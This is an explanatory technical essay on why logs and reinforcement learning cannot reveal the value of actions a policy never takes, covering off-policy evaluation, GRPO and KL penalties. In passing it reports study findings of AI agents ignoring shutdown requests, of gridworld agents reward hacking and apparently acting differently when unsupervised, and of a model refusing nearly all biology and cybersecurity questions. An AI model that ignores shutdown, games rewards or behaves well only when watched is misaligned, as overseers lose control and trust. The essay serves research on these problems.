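# Learning the value of actions that a trained policy never takes

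## Why the outcome of an untaken action is missing from the data

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A loan officer's habits amount to a policy, and so does a trained language model, which assigns probabilities to the possible replies to a request. The *value* of an action is its expected outcome, and the value of a policy is the average outcome of following it across the situations that come up. People who run such systems usually estimate value from records of the situation, the action taken and the outcome. Each record shows the outcome of only the action taken, so if the system always acts the same way in a situation, more records do not help estimate the value of the alternatives. For example, if an AI system refuses every request of a certain kind, its records contain no evidence of what would have happened if it had answered.

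Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have worked on this gap, mostly in fields far from AI safety, such as lending, bail and medicine. The gap is easiest to see in lending.

### Loans that a bank never makes

A bank that approves a loan finds out later whether the borrower repaid. A bank that rejects the application finds out nothing more. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-Sided Feedback*, write the case down with *potential outcomes*, a notation that gives every possible action its own outcome, whether or not anyone takes the action. Let $Y(1)$ be what the bank would earn from an applicant if it approved the loan, and $Y(0)$ what it would earn if it rejected it. A decision rule $\pi$ approves an applicant with features $X$ with probability $\pi(X)$, and its value would ordinarily be

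$$V(\pi) = E\big[\,Y(1)\,\pi(X) + Y(0)\,(1-\pi(X))\,\big].$$

The bank sees at most one of the two outcomes for each applicant. Chu and colleagues drop the second term because the bank neither earns nor loses money on a loan it rejects. That leaves $E[Y(1)\pi(X)]$, but the bank knows $Y(1)$ only for the people it approved.

Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or the *selective labels* problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the second name in 2017, in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. The company had repayment records only for loans the officers had approved. It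 could therefore check whether the model's stricter decisions would have avoided bad loans, but not whether its more lenient ones would have found good borrowers whom the officers had turned away.

A model fitted to the approved applicants can be wrong when applied to everyone else. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why. The model estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of an outcome $Y$ among people with features $X$ whom a human approved ($D=1$), but the bank wants $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance among all applicants with those features. Officers act on information that isn't in the file, so two applicants with identical files, one approved and one rejected, may well differ in how likely they are to repay.

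This is less of a problem for AI systems because, as D'Amour notes, we usually know exactly which inputs an automated system received. If the log keeps all of them, no unrecorded information influenced the system's choices, and any remaining variation in those choices comes from random sampling. But the log still has no outcomes for actions the system never takes.

### Positivity, and two ways for it to fail

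Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out the usual route from records to potential outcomes. It needs three assumptions. *Consistency* means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the action actually taken. *Exchangeability* means that, among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of action had nothing to do with the potential outcomes. *Positivity* means that every action of interest has some probability in every group of cases. Given all three, the average outcome of an action $a$ is

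$$E[Y(a)] = \sum_z E[\,Y \mid A=a, Z=z\,]\;\Pr(Z=z).$$

The formula groups cases by their features $z$, averages the outcomes in each group over the cases where $a$ happened, and adds up these averages, weighted by group size. If $a$ never happens in even one group, that group has no outcomes to average, so its term is undefined and so is the whole sum.

For policies, the condition compares two of them. The *logging policy* $\pi_0$ produced the records, and the *target policy* $\pi$ is the one whose value somebody wants. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, require that

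$$\pi_0(a \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{for every situation } x \text{ and action } a \text{ with } \pi(a \mid x) > 0.$$

They call this condition positivity or full support (others call it overlap), and they call the places where it fails blind spots. Whether it holds depends on the rule being judged. If a bank rejects all applicants under 21, its records can be used to judge another rule that also rejects them, but not a rule that would lend to some of them.

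A group can be empty for two reasons. A *structural* zero means that the action cannot occur in that situation, while a *practical* zero means that it can occur but is too rare to have turned up in the sample. According to *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023), a structural failure does not improve even with an infinite sample, whereas a practical one comes from chance or small datasets. Zivich and colleagues describe a structural zero as a problem of *identifiability* (whether unlimited data could settle the answer) and a practical zero as a problem of *estimability* (whether the available sample can).

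An empty cell in the data doesn't show whether an outcome was impossible or just didn't occur in the sample. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with a small table that sorts 246 people into four groups by two yes-or-no features. In one group, all 15 people took the action under study. Two different populations could have produced this table. In one, nobody in that group can go without the action. In the other, each person in the group has a 1 percent chance of going without it, so a sample of 15 would show an empty cell about 86 times in 100. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* describes positivity as the only one of the three assumptions that one can check directly against the data. That check can reveal that a cell is empty, but explaining why requires knowledge of how the system works.

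The distinction between structural and practical zeros is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Doctors do not give penicillin to patients with a known allergy except by mistake, so the probability is not strictly zero, but Zivich and colleagues still call the violation structural. Similarly, a language model's output layer normally assigns every possible reply a positive probability, unless the sampling software cuts off the unlikely ones. Strictly speaking, then, a refusal instilled by training is a practical zero. But if the chance of an answer is one in a trillion, a log of a billion requests will almost certainly contain none. A filter that intercepts the request before the model can reply produces a structural zero by design. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) uses the term "near violation" for cases where the action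 does occur, but so rarely that estimates become unstable.

### Refusing, cooperating and stopping

Sometimes a policy never takes an action because a safeguard deliberately blocks it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's own answers to those queries don't exist. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average.

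According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the independent testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published two sets of scores for the model, one that included the answers Opus 4.8 gave instead and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Either is a reasonable way to handle the missing answers, but neither gives the score Fable 5 would have earned by answering. Anthropic also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Their use generates some of the missing outcomes, but only for hand-picked users, so the data has the same selection problem as the bank's data on approved applicants.

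An action can disappear from the data without anyone forbidding it, as cooperation can in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns more in any single round, yet both players do better if both cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on this game by ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes actions more probable when they earn more reward. The models' average rewards began above the all-defect level and drifted down to it. In one comparison, the team removed a term that encourages reciprocity from its own method. Every run then ended in greedy play at 1.0 points a round, with no spread between runs, against an average of 2.96 with the term in place. A log from the end of the greedy runs would show only mutual defection,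 so it would not record what a cooperative move would have earned. The 2.96 figure cannot stand in for that missing value, because it comes from a different pair of players, and what a cooperative move earns depends on how the partner responds to it.

The last case is *shutdown compliance*, meaning that a system stops when an authorised operator asks it to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, both sets of software tasks. Most of these models never or almost never carried on after a request, so there is little or no record of what happens when they do. A system that always carried on would instead have no record of stopping, but no model in the study came close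 to that. The highest overall rate of non-compliance was 47.5 percent, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, in runs where it could not verify who had sent the request.

### Who is learning, and what they want to know

An agent in training gets a reward only for the action it takes, but it can try a different action next time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) works out the best policy for a decision-maker that sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, in the simplest case where all applicants look alike. The threshold for acceptance should start low, while each acceptance still provides useful information, and rise as outcomes come in. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2021) shows that, for a common family of prediction models, a learner that doesn't adjust for this one-sided sample can settle on a worse solution or never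 reach the best one.

The other party is the *overseer*, the person or organisation that trains, judges or tests the system, here by reading its logs afterwards. An overseer cannot make the agent act differently in a finished log, but it can commission a new test or bring in outside knowledge, such as how a filter works or what experts think of an answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may overstate how well a system performs, which could mislead the overseer. Documentation that the EU's AI Act requires could then leave out the outcomes that matter most to a regulator.

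A question about an untaken action may concern its *propensity*, the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ that the system takes it, or its *consequence*, the expected outcome $E[Y(a) \mid x]$ if the system does. If the system had thousands of opportunities to take the action and never did, the log is decent evidence that the action is rare, and there are statistical methods for estimating how rare. But the log can't be used to learn the consequence. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) states that such logs contain no information about the reward from actions that the logging policy never chose.

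A good study of how often a model takes an action can be mistaken for a study of what the action leads to. On the two benchmarks, Biyani and colleagues showed each model a recorded history containing a shutdown request and classified its reply, without executing any task commands. This measures how often a model would carry on, but not what carrying on would have done or what would have been lost by stopping. The consequences of an action the system never takes hardly matter while the policy and the situations stay the same. They become important once a user finds a way around the refusal or a developer retrains the system to take the action, and the old logs don't record them.

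### Ten thousand tasks

In a hypothetical example, an operator has a log of 10,000 tasks that an AI agent carried out, each scored from 0 to 1 for how well it turned out. No shutdown request arrived in 8,000 of the tasks, and their mean score was 0.75. In the other 2,000, a request arrived but the agent continued every time, and the mean score was 0.60.

| Situation | Tasks | Mean score when the agent continues | Mean score when the agent stops |
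|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown request | 8,000 | 0.75 | not needed |
| Shutdown request | 2,000 | 0.60 | ? |

The value of the logging policy is easy to compute:

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.72.$$

The operator would like to know what a different policy would have scored, one that behaves identically in the 8,000 ordinary tasks and stops in the 2,000 where someone asks it to. Write $m$ for the mean score that those 2,000 tasks would have had if the agent had stopped. The target policy's value is then

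$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times m = 0.60 + 0.2\,m,$$

and $m$ is the question mark in the table.

Neither the 0.60 nor the 0.75 in the log is a reliable estimate of $m$. The 0.60 comes from tasks in which an operator asked the agent to stop but it continued. The 0.75 comes from tasks in which nobody asked it to stop. Those tasks may differ from the ones with requests, since operators presumably ask for a reason, often because something has started to go wrong. The scoring scale keeps $m$ between 0 and 1, but it does that for any score. Another ten million tasks from the same agent would make the 0.60 and the 0.75 more precise, but they would add no information about $m$ if the agent kept ignoring every request.

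## How training drives an action's probability to zero and keeps it there

Suppose that, in the last example, the tasks with a shutdown request would have scored 0.80 on average if the agent had stopped, against 0.60 when it continued. Ordinary training methods can leave the agent continuing forever, even though it is trained on that score and can try stopping. These methods learn from the actions the policy takes, so as an action becomes rarer, they get less of the evidence that could make it common again.

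### Estimates that never get corrected

The simplest kind of learner, called greedy, keeps a running average of the reward from each action and always takes the action with the highest average. Suppose its average for continuing is already about 0.60, and stopping scores 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. If the learner tries stopping once and scores 0, which happens one time in five, it never stops again, because continuing has the higher average. Its estimate for stopping then remains at 0 however long training lasts.

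If the learner instead overrates stopping, it keeps stopping, and the new scores bring the average down towards the true value. The errors that last are therefore underestimates.

Setting every estimate very high at the start makes the learner try each action at least once, but a single unlucky result can still make it stop choosing an action permanently. Taking a random action now and then eventually corrects the estimate, but it means the learner sometimes takes actions that look worse.

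### Small probabilities, small updates

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually works without a table of averages. It adjusts the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. If each action $a$ has a score $z_a$, the *softmax* function turns the scores into a policy:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Let $q(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$, and $V = \sum_b \pi(b)\,q(b)$ the average reward of the policy. A *policy-gradient* method changes each score in proportion to the effect of that change on $V$. Raising $z_a$ slightly increases $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and reduces every other $\pi(b)$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Adding up the effects on $V$ gives

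$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(q(a) - V\big).$$

The term in brackets is the action's *advantage*, the amount by which its value exceeds the policy's average. The factor $\pi(a)$ in front shrinks the update for a rare action, however large its advantage.

When an agent has only two actions, stopping with a value of 0.80 and continuing with a value of 0.60, the update for stopping is $0.2\,\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of stopping. The update is 0.05 when the agent stops half the time, 0.0002 when it stops once in a thousand requests, and 0.0000002 when it stops once in a million. The time needed to make stopping common is roughly proportional to $1/\pi$ at the start of training, so an agent that starts at one in a million needs about a thousand times as long as one that starts at one in a thousand.

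Training can also make a good action less likely. Suppose the agent has a third option, asking the operator a question, which gives a reward of 0.30, and that it continues 60 percent of the time, asks 39 percent and stops 1 percent. The policy's average reward is then 0.485. Stopping has the largest advantage (0.315, against 0.115 for continuing), but training multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, so the softmax score rises by 0.069 for continuing and by only 0.003 for stopping. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so stopping becomes less likely even though it is the best of the three actions.

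Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule. For two outcomes $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p$ and advantages $A$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j.$$

They describe a feedback loop in which the outcome that is ahead gets the larger update and pulls further ahead, and they call this irreversible. That seems too strong for the example here. Once the agent continues almost every time, the policy's average reward is close to 0.60, stopping is the only action with a positive advantage, and its probability slowly recovers under the same equation. But this recovery relies on exact gradients and unlimited time. A real training run estimates the gradient from samples, so an action with a probability of one in a million gets almost no update at nearly every step and a full-sized update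 only when the policy takes it. If training ends before that happens, the action's probability stays about where it was.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which cancels the factor $\pi(a)$. In a small grid task with several equally good endings, the corrected method found all of them, while the standard method settled on one. However, the corrected method estimates the probabilities from sampled outcomes, so it too cannot reinforce an outcome that is never sampled.

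### Groups in which every answer scores the same

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

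Suppose that a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe answer 0, and that the model gives a safe answer with probability $p$. All $G$ answers are safe with probability $p^G$ and all are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the group contains both kinds with probability

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

For groups of eight and $p = 0.001$, this comes to 0.008, or about one group in 125. For $p = 0.000001$, it is about one in 125,000. A run of 100,000 groups would contain about 800 mixed groups if $p = 0.001$, but would have a 45 percent chance of containing none if $p = 0.000001$.

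GRPO strongly reinforces a rare safe answer, but only if the policy samples one. In a group of eight, a single safe answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the seven unsafe ones get about −0.4 each.

The formula is symmetric in $p$, so a behavior the model always shows is as hard to change as one it never shows. If a model refuses every harmless question on some topic, and each refusal gets the same low reward, GRPO does not push the model toward answering.

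Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, derived the formula to explain what they had seen in safety training. They used GRPO to train reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families on harmful prompts, with groups of eight answers and a reward that depended only on whether the answer was safe. In half of the groups, every answer was unsafe. On difficult prompts, the model kept giving mostly unsafe answers throughout training, and those answers became more varied in meaning.

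The variety comes from the *entropy bonus*, a term that many developers add to encourage exploration. It rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more answers. When all the advantages are zero, training follows only this bonus, with weight $\lambda_H$, and a penalty with weight $\lambda_{KL}$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that, among equally rewarded unsafe answers, the best policy is then

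$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL} + \lambda_H}.$$

Since $\alpha$ is below 1, this policy is flatter than the reference. With equal weights, two unsafe answers go from 90 and 10 percent to 75 and 25 percent. The theorem's set excludes safe answers. If it included them, the bonus would also raise the probability of a rare safe answer, but by no more than that of an equally rare unsafe one.

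A remedy called Beacon trains the model to reproduce a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt. This is ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of the reference answer even if the model would never have sampled it. Beacon also discards the sampled answers with the least contrast, rewards harmful and harmless prompts differently, and penalises drift from the original model on harmless prompts only.

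Qwen3-8B's average error rate over four tests was 19.57 percent before safety training, 15.52 percent after GRPO and 1.88 percent after Beacon. Three of the tests count harmful answers, and the fourth counts refusals of harmless requests. Three existing methods for handling groups that lack contrast averaged between 16.09 and 16.54 percent, slightly worse than plain GRPO.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the safe references. When the team added them to a version that only filtered the samples, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose from 24.34 to 49.74 percent. But when the team removed them from the full method, that share barely changed, from 50.64 to 50.38 percent, although the average error rose from 1.88 to 4.68 percent. One possible reason is that Beacon's reward comes from a *reward model*, a model trained to score answers. Its graded scores can rank the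 least bad of eight unsafe answers above the rest, and so gradually move the policy towards safe ones.

### Zeros inherited from the reference model

The penalty for drifting from the reference model imposes its own limit. Developers normally begin reinforcement learning with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text, and they keep a copy of it as the reference. Training then maximises

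$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where the sum is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for the policy gives

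$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the reward.

An answer with a small but nonzero reference probability can become much more likely. Suppose its reference probability is one in a million and it earns 1 more than any other answer, with $\beta = 0.1$. The exponential multiplies its weight by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so its probability at the optimum is about 2 percent. With $\beta = 0.05$ it would be over 99 percent. For answers like this one, the penalty is a smaller obstacle than sampling the answer in the first place. Training reaches the optimum only if it samples the answer along the way, and with groups of eight that would happen about once in 125,000 groups at the start.

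Even before reinforcement learning starts, then, a lot depends on which answers the model already gives with reasonable probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this property, which they call coverage. Where $\pi$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat\pi$ the model fitted to it, they define

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

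This is the fraction of the data made up of responses that are at least $N$ times rarer under the model than in the data. A low value means good coverage. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the best. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

Their simplest example shows how a zero can arise from data alone. A model is fitted by maximum likelihood to tosses of a coin that has a small true probability $p$ of landing heads. A dataset of $1/p$ tosses has about a 37 percent chance of containing no heads, and the fitted probability of heads is then exactly zero. This loss barely affects the coverage measure, since heads makes up only a fraction $p$ of the data. A model can therefore have excellent average coverage and still give no probability to the action of interest.

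In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how the starting probability affects training. They started with ordinary base models and two altered versions of each, one fine-tuned to produce a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates more often and one fine-tuned to suppress it. They then trained all of the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the exact quotation.

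| Model | Base, before | Base, after | Boosted, before | Boosted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All four suppressed versions started at 0.00 percent and stayed there. That figure means no successes in 10,000 samples, so the true probability may have been positive but tiny. The largest base model in the table failed completely while a smaller one succeeded, which suggests that starting probability mattered more here than size. Qwen2-7B's own success rate stayed flat for about 40 training steps before rising sharply.

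Clay and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one for closeness to the quotation, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to correct the answer. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 percent. Partial credit helps because the policy can move towards the target through answers it does sample. Credit for correct intermediate steps had a larger effect on a competition mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.92 percent to 92.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when only the final answer counted.

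They conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, but their results support a narrower claim. The successes started from 0.48 and 3.92 percent, while every model that started at 0.00 percent ended there, with or without partial credit. On the mathematics problem, the suppressed model reached an average reward of about 0.6, the combined reward for the five intermediate steps, but never gave the right final answer in 128 tries.

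### Shortcuts in a text gridworld

In every case so far, the reward has favoured the missing action. In safety problems it often does not, and then finding the action may not be enough. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied both kinds of case. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles from 2017, into text. A language model sees the grid as characters, moves one square at a time, and gets no description of the goal. Training uses an *observed reward*, and some puzzles also have a hidden score that reflects what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles, using GRPO with groups of four.

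In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. The models instead learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. At the two larger sizes, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden score ended near 0, whereas completing laps gives a hidden score of about 50. Çağatan and Zhao report that training never sampled the policy of completing laps. Sampling it might not have changed much, because laps earn barely more observed reward than the shortcut. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a far larger model, completed laps without any training on the puzzle and earned an observed reward of 24.

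In Absent Supervisor, the short path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent incurs a penalty, but only while a supervisor is present. The hidden score includes the penalty either way. Çağatan and Zhao again blame a lack of exploration and say that the models never discover the safe path around the tile. That explanation fits the smaller models better than the largest one. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40, which is roughly the maximum and would hardly have been possible if it were incurring the penalty in supervised episodes. It probably took the safe path when the supervisor was present and the short path otherwise, since that earns the most observed reward. If so, training had sampled the safe path, and more exploration would not have made the agent take it when unsupervised.

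Island Navigation is a cleaner test because the observed reward there is also the true measure of success. The agent has to reach a goal without walking into water. The smaller models treated water as the goal. Walking into it ends the episode and avoids the penalty for each further step, so within a group, episodes that ended quickly in water scored higher than those in which the agent wandered. GRPO therefore had large reward differences to learn from, but none of them favored reaching the goal. At 14 billion parameters, one run found the goal and reached a near-perfect score of about 45, but other runs did not reliably repeat this.

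Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- They assigned credit to individual steps rather than whole episodes, and saw the same failures in the two puzzles where they tested this.
- They told the model to explore and to question the obvious move. It explored more at first, then settled on the same shortcut in Absent Supervisor.
- They showed the model its last ten steps instead of its last two, with no improvement.
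- They added an entropy bonus. A small one changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

The entropy bonus probably fails because it varies the choice of individual tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), whereas a lap or a detour requires many coordinated moves. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that variety in tokens and variety in final answers can move in opposite directions. In one model, reinforcement learning raised the average entropy per token from 0.44 to 0.52 while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

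Another approach is to vary the prompt. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) added different strategy instructions, such as a hint to look for symmetry, to mathematics problems during training. They then trained the model to reproduce the resulting correct answers without the instructions. This improved Qwen3-1.7B's average score on new problems by 5.0 percent relative to a standard variant of GRPO. It did not help Qwen3-4B, whose base model could not solve more problems with the instructions than without them when given 256 attempts per problem.

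### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers

These mechanisms suggest that reinforcement learning should make a model better at what it already does sometimes and worse at what it does rarely. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ attempts. It measures reliability when $k$ is 1, and roughly how many of the questions the model can answer at all when $k$ is in the thousands.

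Wu and colleagues compared several models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They counted a question as lost if only the original model solved it, and as gained if only the trained model did. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, lost 175 questions and gained 48. Every model they tested lost more questions than it gained overall, but could still solve most of the questions it had solved before training.

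On a puzzle about counting legs, another version of ProRL answered 28 percent of questions correctly with one attempt each, compared with 4 percent for its base model. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the base model reached 40 percent and the trained model only 30 percent. On a graph-colouring task, however, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, and both models reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts.

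The ratio of 175 losses to 48 gains exaggerates the difference, because the base model had solved 2,563 questions and failed only 841. Training lost about 7 percent of the solved questions and gained about 6 percent of the unsolved ones. Some of these losses and gains may also be due to chance, since a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts can easily be counted as solved in one sample and not in another.

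*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve each problem within 64 random samples, so for these problems training had made existing answers more reliable. The paper also finds that longer training modestly improves reasoning itself.

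Flattening the probabilities after training does not necessarily restore the lost variety. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) found that in recent reasoning models the most likely next token typically has more than 90 percent of the probability. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, used to increase the number of problems that models solved in several attempts, but in some newer models it has no effect or reduces that number. The models' intermediate layers still contain more uncertainty than the final one, and Tan and colleagues used this to recover a little variety, raising accuracy over 16 attempts by about one percentage point.

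The range of answers can also grow. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same problems, once with supervised learning from worked solutions and once with a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per question, supervised learning maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised success rates with one attempt and with 256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

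In both cases the new answers came from outside the policy. Mathematics suits this approach because a program can grade any solution, even one the model has never produced, so a teacher only has to supply candidates. There is no such program for grading a stopped task or a cooperative move in a repeated game.

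## Off-policy evaluation and what it does with a missing action

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of a target policy from records produced by a different policy, the logging policy. Its three standard methods can all work well when the logging policy sometimes takes each action that the target policy would take. When one of those actions is missing from the log, the methods usually still return a number, without warning.

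In the log of 10,000 agent tasks, the mean score was 0.75 in the 8,000 tasks without a shutdown request and 0.60 in the 2,000 where the agent ignored one. Suppose again that stopping would have scored 0.80 in those 2,000, although the operator doesn't know this. The target policy, which stops when asked, then has a value of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the logging policy.

### Weighting the records

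*Inverse propensity weighting* gives a record more weight if the target policy takes the recorded action more often than the logging policy does. For $n$ records of a situation $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i .$$

If the agent had stopped in response to 10 percent of the requests, the log would contain about 200 stops. Each would get a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$, so together they would represent all 2,000 requests. The tasks in which the agent ignored a request would get a weight of zero, because the target policy never ignores requests.

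To see what happens when the agent never stops, write $q(x,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in situation $x$. The logging policy takes $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, so the expected contribution of a record from situation $x$ is

$$\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0} \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a) \;=\; \sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)>0} \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a).$$

The logging probability cancels, as intended, but the sum covers only the actions that the logging policy can take. The true value also includes the set $U(x)$ of actions that it never takes. Subtracting the true value from the expected estimate gives the bias that Sachdeva and colleagues derive:

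$$\text{bias} = -E_x\Big[\sum_{a \in U(x)} \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)\Big].$$

The formula divides only by the probabilities of logged actions, so the operator never sees a division-by-zero error. In the example, the estimate is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.60$ and the bias is $-0.2 \times 0.80 = -0.16$. An operator who compared 0.60 with 0.72 would reject the better policy.

Leaving an action out has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, and whether zero is a low or a high reward depends on the scale. Suppose the operator subtracts 1 from every score, so that scores run from −1 to 0. The estimate becomes $0.8 \times (-0.25) = -0.20$, which is 0.80 on the original scale, and the target policy now looks better than it is. Sachdeva and colleagues found that the same shift in rewards, from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, made policies trained with weighting much worse.

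A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. It gives $6{,}000/8{,}000 = 0.75$ on either scale, which amounts to assuming that a stopped task scores the same as a task without a request.

The weights can be used to measure the size of the gap, but not the outcomes of the missing actions. Sachdeva and colleagues define the *support divergence* as the probability that the target policy takes an action the logging policy never takes, and they prove that this probability and the expected mean weight add up to 1. In the example the mean weight is 0.8, so the target policy takes actions with no logged data 20 percent of the time.

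The same bias can lead a search for the best policy to the wrong one, however large the log is. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If 60 percent of the bad policy's actions are missing from the log and each is worth −1, weighting leaves out their contribution of −0.6 and estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's.

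### Predicting the outcome

The *direct method* fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ to the recorded outcomes and averages its predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

For a missing action, the prediction is an extrapolation from other actions or other situations, and it can depend entirely on how the operator sets up the model. Take ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients. If one regression covers both actions and has a coefficient for the effect of stopping, that coefficient stays at zero because no record includes stopping. The model then predicts about 0.60 for stopping, the same as for continuing, and the target policy's estimated value is 0.72. If the operator instead fits a separate regression for each action, every coefficient in the stopping model stays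 at zero, so it predicts 0 for stopping and the policy's estimated value is 0.60.

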